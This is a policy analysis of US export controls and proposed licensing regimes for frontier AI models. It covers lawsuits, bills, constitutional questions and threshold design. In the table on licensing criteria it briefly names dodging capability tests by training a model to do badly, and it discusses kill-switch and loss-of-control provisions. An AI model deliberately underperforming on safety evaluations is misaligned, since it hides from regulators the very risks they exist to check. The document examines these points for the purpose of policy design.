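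Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes litigation software, sued the US in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company was building Fable into products that draft and manage cases, and some of its developers work from Canada. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

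Legion argues that no existing classification covers access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* recounts. This argument is weak on its own, because section 744.22(b) lets BIS act on any item under the regulations, listed or not. Legion's stronger claim, which MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) also reports, is that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion more or less has to argue this, because the Act exempts export decisions from the ordinary statute under which courts review federal agencies. A company challenging an order must therefore show that the government had no power to issue it, not just that the order was hasty or badly reasoned.

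The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. That gave the company most of what it wanted, so a judge may well find nothing left to decide. Legion's best answer would be that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them. No court is known to have ruled on whether using a model remotely counts as an export, so the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same question.

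Congress could settle this by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 Act controls. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, when the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* tracker still shows it before the Senate Banking Committee.

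*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), published by Senator Dave McCormick's office, states that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access", which is awkward for the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thought new authority was necessary. Courts tend to be wary of that inference, since legislators also write bills to confirm powers they think an agency already has. The bill would make remote access controllable, but BIS would still have to establish that a model is a controlled item.

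### Three ways to design the control

A government that wanted a lasting export control on frontier models could apply it to the weights, to remote access or to a named capability. The differences are easiest to see through three users: a hospital in London that wants a model to check its software for flaws, an Indian engineer on a work visa at the developer's California office, and a software firm in Shanghai.

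| Design | London hospital | Indian engineer | Shanghai firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can use the model online; can hold a copy only under strict security conditions | Can use the model; may need a licence to handle the weights | Cannot get the weights; can use the model online unless the developer or another rule prevents it |
| Remote access, worldwide (the June letter) | Loses access | Loses access until the government grants an exemption | Loses access |
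| Remote access, by company headquarters | Keeps access | Keeps access | Needs a licence |
| Named capability (0Y521) | Needs a licence for a listed model unless BIS writes an exception | Needs a licence for a listed model unless BIS writes an exception | Needs a licence for a listed model and will probably not get it; can buy weaker ones |

The Biden administration tried the first design in its last days. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers, mainly to ration advanced chips, and also put the first export controls on model weights. Under these controls, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes them, nobody could send the weights of a covered model to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere abroad, only companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close allies could store the weights, and only in data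 centers that met strict security standards.

The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later used. King & Spalding note that it exempted models below that threshold and models with published weights. Weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology could also fall under the rule. A developer could therefore escape the control by publishing a model's weights, even though publication defeats the control's purpose more completely than anything else the developer could do.

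The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS officials were told not to enforce it. The formal repeal came 18 months later, on November 19, 2026, as part of a rule about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this rule deleted the control list's entry for model weights. The United States has used export law to stop people from querying a model, but its control list no longer covers the weights that would let them run the model themselves.

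An export control on model weights is well suited to the risk of theft or of a copy that nobody can recall. It barely affects the hospital and does nothing about a Shanghai firm that opens an account. Whether it covers the engineer depends on how the drafters treat deemed exports. A sensible version would exempt vetted staff, because the developer cannot build the model without them.

The same November rule contains a much more careful control on remote access, but it covers only chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance, or the capacity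 of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The public has 60 days to comment.

BIS attached the licence to the physical chip and made the later remote use a condition, so it did not have to declare that using a distant computer is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. A control on models could also test where a customer has its headquarters, which would leave the hospital and the engineer unaffected. But it could not attach the licence to a physical item, because none changes hands, so it would probably need the bill now in the Senate to pass. The volume threshold would also work poorly for models, because a single working attack on a power company might take one account and a few hours, while training a rival model takes an enormous amount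 of computing.

The third design bases controls on what the model can do. Mayer Brown propose that BIS list the technical parameters that concern it under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that deserve control but are not yet on the control list. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. It listed four technical features and controlled only software with all four, so a company could check the list to see whether its software was covered.

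For a frontier model, the entry might describe the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The Shanghai firm could then keep buying models that lack this ability, and developers could plan with the threshold in mind. BIS would have to decide whether to list the underlying model or the product with its safeguards on. That choice would have settled much of the argument in June, since Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

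This category requires a licence for every country except Canada, so a hospital in Toronto could use a listed model without a licence but one in London could not, unless BIS added an exception. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS renews it or moves the item to a permanent place on the list. This is useful because a capability that seems alarming today may be in every model a year later. The entry defines only the item, so it would still be unclear whether remote use counts as an export.

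The most workable combination is probably a published capability threshold, a licence requirement limited to countries and users of concern, and a separate control on the weights of the same models. The government came close to one part of this on June 26, when Lutnick's second letter exempted selected Mythos 5 partners and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. An ordinary rule would have contained exceptions like these from the start.

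### What encryption controls taught about exceptions

The United States had a similar experience with encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Until 1996 the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition. Only weak versions could be exported easily. These typically used 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. American browsers therefore came in a strong domestic edition and a weak foreign one. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message protected by the foreign edition in eight days, using about 120 computers.

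Officials responded by making exceptions for one kind of customer after another. They started with banks, and in 1998 they added insurers, medical organizations and online merchants in about 45 countries. Each exception was reasonable, but each required somebody to decide what counted as a bank or a hospital. In January 2000 the government largely stopped sorting customers this way. After a one-time technical review, companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to almost anyone outside a few embargoed countries. Foreign nationals could also work on encryption at American firms without a licence.

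Two of the lessons carry over well. The exemption for foreign staff had little downside and removed one of the control's most damaging effects on the companies themselves. The one-time review also gave exporters an end point. Under today's version, they can ship many products 30 days after filing a request, even if officials have not replied.

In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old, weaker encryption made for export, 15 years after the export rule behind it had ended. Giving foreigners a deliberately weakened version of an AI model that helps defenders could similarly leave allied hospitals exposed.

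The comparison with encryption has limits. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and once it was on the internet, licensing could not stop people abroad from getting it. A frontier model behind remote access is much harder to copy, so controls on it may stay effective for longer. Encryption is also mainly a defensive tool, while a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. The case for generous exceptions is therefore strongest for known defenders and weaker for the general public abroad.

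## Writing a release licence into law

The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 under a law that contains no safety test. If Congress wants developers to pass a safety test before a major release, it has to create a release licence in a separate statute. Eight parts of that statute matter most, and omitting any of them would cause predictable problems.

| Part | What it settles | What goes wrong without it |
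|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which models, and which acts, need a licence | Developers discover that the law covers them after they have spent the money |
| Duty | What a developer must do, and may not do until it has approval | The agency can ask but cannot insist |
| Licensing body | Who decides | Several offices can delay a release and none can approve it |
| Power to set standards | Who writes the technical requirements, and how they change | Congress freezes a test that models outgrow, or officials improvise |
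| Deadline | How long the agency has, and what follows if it is late | Delay becomes a refusal without reasons |
| Sanction | What an unlicensed release costs | Developers treat the fine as a business expense |
| Emergency power | Who can halt a released model, and for how long | Officials use a law written for something else |
| Court review | Who hears appeals, how fast, and who must prove what | The developer's only remedy is to please the agency |

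The deadline is hard to draft because the law must say what happens if the agency misses it. If the licence is then granted automatically, an agency short of testers will eventually let a dangerous model through, but if it is refused automatically, the agency has little reason to hurry. Drug law uses both rules. A company may start human trials 30 days after filing its plan unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. An AI statute could likewise allow release to a small group of vetted users after a fixed wait unless the agency objects, and require explicit approval for wider release.

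The Secure A.I. Development Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine for non-compliance at $100,000 a day or more. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the minimum fine would be roughly 7% of its revenue, and a developer racing a competitor might well pay it.

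### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants as models

Most designs for an AI licence borrow from the FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The FDA approves a drug for stated uses. The maker tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then usually in three phases of human trials, and the agency reviews the whole file before sales begin. Since 1962 the maker has had to show that the drug is effective as well as safe. Monitoring continues after approval. Mark and Scher like this model because the regulator deals with the company at every stage, which should leave fewer surprises after approval.

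The comparison with drugs fails because some users will try to make a model dangerous, whereas patients don't try to make a pill poisonous. A trial with 3,000 patients gives a decent estimate of how often a common side effect occurs, but testing a model with 3,000 ordinary users reveals almost nothing about what one skilled attacker could extract from it. A general-purpose model also has no short list of intended uses to test.

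The FAA first approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate. It then approves the factory, and each aircraft built there needs its own airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer shows through calculations, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets a published code. For large airliners, any failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. When a design has a novel feature that the code doesn't cover, the agency writes "special conditions" for it, a power that an AI regulator would need constantly.

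Engineers have decades of data on how often aircraft parts fail through wear or accident, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance that a model helps someone attack a power grid. Aviation also shows the risk of leaving checks to industry. The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and Congress tightened supervision of such delegation in 2020.

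Nuclear licensing traditionally has two steps, a construction permit and an operating licence. The applicant submits a safety analysis that describes the accidents the plant must withstand and how its systems would handle them. Mark and Scher take from this the idea of building in accident prevention, such as keeping a model off outside networks and stopping anyone from copying its weights out.

The NRC also offers the closest precedent for testing defences against deliberate attack. It publishes a general description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel, keeps the details secret, and sends mock assault teams to test the guards about every three years. AI testers could likewise publish a description of the attacker and keep the specific attacks private. The comparison is otherwise weak, because a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while anyone who steals a model's weights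 can run copies anywhere.

Nuclear licensing also shows the danger of requiring a second approval after most of the money has been spent. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because of a dispute over how to evacuate the area. The NRC created a combined licence in 1989 so applicants could settle more questions before building.

### A worked design with two gates

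Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe: A Schematic for Approval Regulation of Frontier AI* (2024) adapts the approval systems for drugs and aircraft to the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and scrutiny would continue after release.

The two approvals must rest on different evidence. Before training there is no model to test, so the regulator can only judge forecasts, security arrangements and the plan for later tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the developer present these as a safety case, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe. Before deployment, testers can examine the model itself. If the results are poor, the regulator can require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of refusing approval.

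The first gate covers risks that a release licence misses, including theft of the weights and dangerous use inside the company, but it could also block every company. On RAND's five-level scale for the security of model weights, level three means a company can probably thwart criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* judged in 2024 that no company had reached that level. A law that demanded it immediately would have halted frontier training in the United States then, so a sensible statute would phase the requirement in.

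Salvador names five difficulties:

- Developers may deploy a model without permission.
- The regulator must specify what makes a model ready.
- Its experiments must be reliable.
- It needs a way to filter out safe models early.
- It has to keep the overhead down.

The second and third look hardest. A government cannot enforce a readiness standard that nobody knows how to write, though it can detect an unauthorized commercial launch and, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests, make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance.

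### Would the courts allow it?

Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation would probably survive a constitutional challenge. They are probably right, but the outcome depends more on how the law is drafted than they suggest in their summary.

A developer challenging a release licence would begin with the First Amendment, which protects speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over the rule that he needed an export licence to publish encryption software, and a federal court agreed that his source code was speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version a machine runs. It later withdrew its opinion, so the case is not binding precedent. Applying the same distinction, Mark and Scher expect the Constitution to protect training algorithms but not weights. They also expect it to protect what people write with a model's help, which gives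 a developer at least an argument against limits on remote access. The question is still open. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

If a model does involve protected speech, a release licence is a prior restraint, because the government stops the speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts deeply distrust prior restraints. To suppress a particular publication, such as a research paper, the government has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Courts are more tolerant of general licensing procedures with safeguards, which is how Mark and Scher classify limits on model releases.

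The safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. The censor must decide within a short fixed period, a court must rule promptly, and the censor must carry the burden of proof. The last condition fits awkwardly with approval regulation for AI, which would require the developer to prove that its product is safe, as a drug company does.

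In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit rule that applies regardless of what people say needs clear standards and access to the courts, but not all the *Freedman* procedures. A licensing standard based on whether a model can break into a well-defended network looks more like a product test, while one that forbids the model to discuss certain subjects would look like censorship. Congress could therefore defend a statute more easily in court if it described dangerous functions rather than forbidden text. An unpublished standard would be hard to defend under either *Freedman* or *Thomas*, because courts object to licensing officials whose discretion has no stated limits.

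Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance, so officials could not safely rely on an old statute to license the whole industry. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have accepted very broad principles, and a duty to prevent specified catastrophic harms would almost certainly qualify.

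Speed is the bigger practical problem, because even a fast rule takes months. To make a binding rule, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final version, which developers can then challenge. Congress can reduce the delay by having the acceptable level of risk set in a formal rule and letting the agency update test methods through guidance, or through conditions in each licence, as the FAA does for novel aircraft.

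Due process is less of an obstacle. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer whose model meets the published conditions has something definite to defend in court if the law says the agency "shall" license such models, but much less if it says the agency "may".

### Powers in force in Europe and China

The European Union lets developers release a general-purpose model without prior approval. Its AI Office can then evaluate the model, and the Commission can request changes or a recall. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

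China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, officials review these services before they launch, so registration is a form of approval. The rules exempt research and internal use that does not serve the Chinese public.

China also publishes much of its test. A 2024 document from its national cybersecurity standards committee calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. By spring 2025 more than 300 services had registered. This shows that a government can screen many AI services. However, much of the screening concerns political content, and running a question bank is far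 quicker than seriously trying to make a model attack a network.

Few countries have built comparable controls for severe risks. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had suitable institutions, but fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for limiting what deployed systems may do.

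### The American proposals of 2026

The most detailed American text, the FRONTIER Act, would license inspectors rather than models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23.

The bill sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

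The verifier decides whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which means a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The standard sets no upper limit on that risk, so a model expected to bring enormous medical progress could pass even if most people would reject the risk it carries.

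If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary carries the burden of proof, and then go to federal court. Violations cost up to $10 million a day.

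These are close to the safeguards in *Freedman*, and Anthropic had almost none of them in June. The section would also be the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the section might not prevent another letter like the one in June, since Commerce could argue that it was acting on a different ground, the diversion of technology to foreign military intelligence. Congress would have to close that gap explicitly.

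The coverage rules have gaps too. A laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing would escape the audit and the verifier, because the upper tiers require both revenue and spending. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods produced equally dangerous models with less computing power. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

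Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, the same day. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would have emergency power to order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would apply to AI companies earning at least $500 million a year, according to a Politico report that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) republished. It would not require developers to obtain a licence.

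Warner's bill requires access to a model before its release, and its fines are for withholding the model, not for failing a test. A July text from the U.S. Senate (2026), apparently of the same bill, defines a frontier model by how well it performs tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The definition sensibly includes models that somebody could modify to reach that level, since some dangerous abilities emerge only after further training.

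An older Senate bill comes closest to a true licence. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, would create a compulsory testing program at the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers that did not take part could not deploy their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that the department would use the test results to help develop standards and licensing procedures. Testing models before writing the standards makes some sense, but developers would spend the first years subject to the deployment ban without a settled standard.

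Dario Amodei of Anthropic has moved toward approval regulation in two steps. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system modeled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only over those risks, with protection against political favoritism.

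In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that adds evaluators working inside the companies, a power to block risky training, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) contrasts the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself. A fixed wait is easy to understand and doesn't depend on an official's judgment, but it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one.

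| Proposal | Main duty | Power to stop a model | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Publish a safety framework; the largest developers hire licensed verifiers | Commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Sent to House committees, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Keep a working means of shutdown | Homeland Security | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061 | Give the NSA the weights 21 days before release | Daily fines for withholding the model | Introduced in the Senate |
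| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Take part in Energy Department tests | Ban on deployment without taking part | Sent to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
| Amodei's outline | Assess risks, admit outside testers and evaluators, wait before AI builds AI | Government can block risky training | Published November 2026 |

Attempts to pass AI bills quickly in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, failed. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried it for an AI Emergency Button Act and met an objection, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 29 Warner tried it for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

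A broader compromise also stalled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. By September 29, it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Some of them want more than the draft offered. Semafor reported that Representative Ro Khanna has called for certification of new models and a new federal agency.

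### Objections to licensing, and the replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing is neither feasible nor effective. The cost of training a model with a given ability keeps falling, so a government that wanted to keep that ability from anyone without a licence would have to police more and more ordinary computing. They also worried that if thousands of products relied on a few licensed models, one flaw would affect them all.

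The first point is a strong argument against a permanent ban on dangerous abilities but a weaker one against licensing frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* counts only five to ten companies that matter, each training a frontier model once or twice a year. It concedes that its proposals lose much of their appeal if better algorithms or scattered computers can replace giant data centers. Who is right therefore depends on how long a new ability stays expensive. A year's delay helps a lot if defenders can use it to patch software, but it helps less against biological weapons, where defenses can take much longer to build.

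Another objection is that licensing protects the companies that already have licences. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would steer its own regulator. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading developer proposes the rules. But compliance costs are unlikely to keep newcomers out of a business where one training run can cost billions, and the FRONTIER Act applies its heaviest duties only to the richest firms. The greater danger is that incumbents help write a standard that suits their own methods. Open rulemaking and a ban on financial ties between developers and testers help reduce that danger.

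Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), doubt that government has the expertise to license AI well. The usual answer is to rely on private verifiers, but this creates other problems. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier whose client's models prove unsafe can keep its licence if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule rewards honest reporting, but it also gives verifiers a reason to report every conceivable weakness, and a regulator could easily miss a serious warning among many trivial ones.

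The Cato Institute complained that the industry could not have foreseen the June letter. That is an argument against unbounded discretion, and a clear statute would address it better than the present arrangement does.

Some critics would rely on liability, which lets companies release what they like and makes them pay for the harm. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when this works better than regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and it avoids the cost of supervising products that never hurt anybody. It works badly when the damage could exceed what the company owns, or when victims are unlikely to win a lawsuit. Frontier AI developers do know more than officials, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt any of them, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Liability is therefore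 a sensible remedy for ordinary harms but not for catastrophes.

The last alternative is disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI describes. Amodei defended this approach while the risks were still vague, because he thought early rules would probably miss the real dangers. He changed his position once models like Mythos made the cyber risk concrete. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that transparency falls short without binding federal standards. The coalition asked that the government rather than the companies write those standards, that independent audits be compulsory, and that states be free to go further.

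A regulator can use disclosure and licensing together. Reports from many developers would show it which abilities are spreading and which safeguards fail, and it needs that evidence to set a reasonable standard for the few models that require a licence.

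## Deciding which models need a licence

A law that licenses only the riskiest models needs a rule to identify them. Legislators and officials have tried four criteria: how much computing went into training, what the model can do in tests, how it ranks against the best current models, and how big its developer is. Ideally, the rule would be clear enough for a developer to tell before training whether it applied, remain meaningful as the technology improved, and be hard to evade. None of the four criteria meets all three requirements.

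| Rule | Can a developer know in advance? | How the line ages | How to dodge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Badly, because smaller training runs reach the same ability each year | Learn from a larger model's answers, or do more of the work at run time |
| Measured capability | Only roughly until late in training | Fairly well, if testers keep the tests fresh | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly |
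| Rank against the frontier | No, because rivals' unreleased models affect it | It moves by itself, but drops dangerous models once rivals pass them | Stay just behind the leader |
| Size of developer | Yes, from the accounts | Slowly, with inflation and growth | Train the model in a new company with little revenue |

### Counting training operations

To estimate the operations in a training run, engineers multiply the number of parameters (another word for weights) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data, this gives:

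6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, but only about a third of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's revoked 2023 order and California's current law.

The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can tell from its plan whether the model will need a licence. But the formula covers only the first phase of training, and much of what makes a model dangerous can come later.

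In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. Training on 2 trillion tokens this way therefore adds 8 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12), or 6.4 × 10^24 operations, which raises the total by 18%, to 4.2 × 10^25. A model that was mediocre at hacking could become very good at it in this phase while the total stays well below 10^26.

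Distillation means training a small model on a large model's answers. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of the large model's output takes 9 × 10^23 operations, a fortieth of the large model's first training phase. Generating those tokens takes another 4 × 10^24, but the total is still below 10^25. The small model won't match the large one at everything, though it may acquire much of a particular skill. Legislators can respond by also covering distilled models. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 covered those distilled from a frontier model if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

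The training count excludes extra computation at run time. If the 400-billion-parameter model has a 1% chance of succeeding at a certain break-in on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, this takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of the training total. Repeated attempts suit hacking because an attacker can usually see at once whether an attack worked.

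A fixed compute threshold also becomes a less reliable guide to risk over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using 10^25 operations about 27 months later. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more models cross the threshold whether or not they are dangerous. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, about two years after GPT-4 had probably been the first. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", which seems about right.

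### Ability, rank and size

Capability is the closest measure of the danger that the law is meant to prevent. The main drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can forecast its capability from smaller models and partly trained versions, but reinforcement learning near the end of training may change the result. A score also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would probably look harmless to testers who allowed it only five. A capability rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, or a developer can stay below the licensing threshold by testing badly.

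A capability threshold also needs revision, though less often. If defenders fix the flaws that models with a certain skill can exploit, those models may no longer need a licence.

A ranking rule covers, say, any model that matches the best three on the market. It updates automatically and limits the agency's workload, but it gives developers almost no warning, because a rival's surprise release can change which models need a licence overnight. It also stops covering a model when competitors overtake it, even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

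The US framework seems to mix two tests, how a model ranks against others and what it can do. It doesn't define "state-of-the-art", which sounds like a ranking, but according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American press reports, the term refers to cyber skills shown in benchmark tests. The article also reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are very likely covered, so the vagueness matters less for those three companies than for the ones just behind them.

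Developer size works best as a second condition that spares universities and start-ups from paperwork, because size alone doesn't measure anything about the model. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies towards its $500 million threshold, so a developer can't get under it simply by moving a model into a subsidiary. A rich laboratory with no sales would still fall below the threshold, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

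### The classified cyber threshold

Under the June order, the NSA director sets the cyber threshold through a classified process. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that, unlike with an ordinary federal standard, the public gets no chance to comment.

Section 3(b)(i) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, but the order sets no deadline for the answer and doesn't require officials to explain it. The answer can also change, because a model below the threshold in March may exceed it after more training in May. A useful ruling would name the version that officials assessed and list the changes that would void the ruling. Export law already has a similar process for ordinary goods. An exporter can ask BIS to classify an item, and the regulations call for an answer within 14 days.

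A published threshold might give hostile governments clues about what worries the NSA and tempt developers to aim just below it. But if a developer avoids needing a licence by making its model worse at hacking, the law has worked. The harm comes when a developer lowers the model's score without reducing its skill, and to do that it mostly needs to know the test tasks.

The case for hiding the test tasks is much stronger than the case for hiding what they measure. OpenAI's published safety policy already describes its highest level of cyber risk, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An attacker would probably gain little from reading a similar sentence in a government rule. Attackers can also learn which models are good at hacking by trying them.

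The argument for publishing the threshold is that developers can't plan around one they don't know. They can't decide to stay below it, budget for a review or warn customers of a delay. De Mooy proposes a compromise long used in export law, in which the government publishes a threshold, such as the length of an encryption key, and keeps its assessment methods secret. The analogy is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas people will argue over what "well-defended" means. A published description would still leave some models in doubt, but far fewer than now.

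The secrecy around the rest of the framework is harder to defend. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that independent testers need the unclassified terms to know whether the government checks for the kind of behavior that led to the Hugging Face attack. It does not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. In the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

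### Open-weight and foreign models

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the August framework excluded open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy. Axios had heard the same from its own sources.

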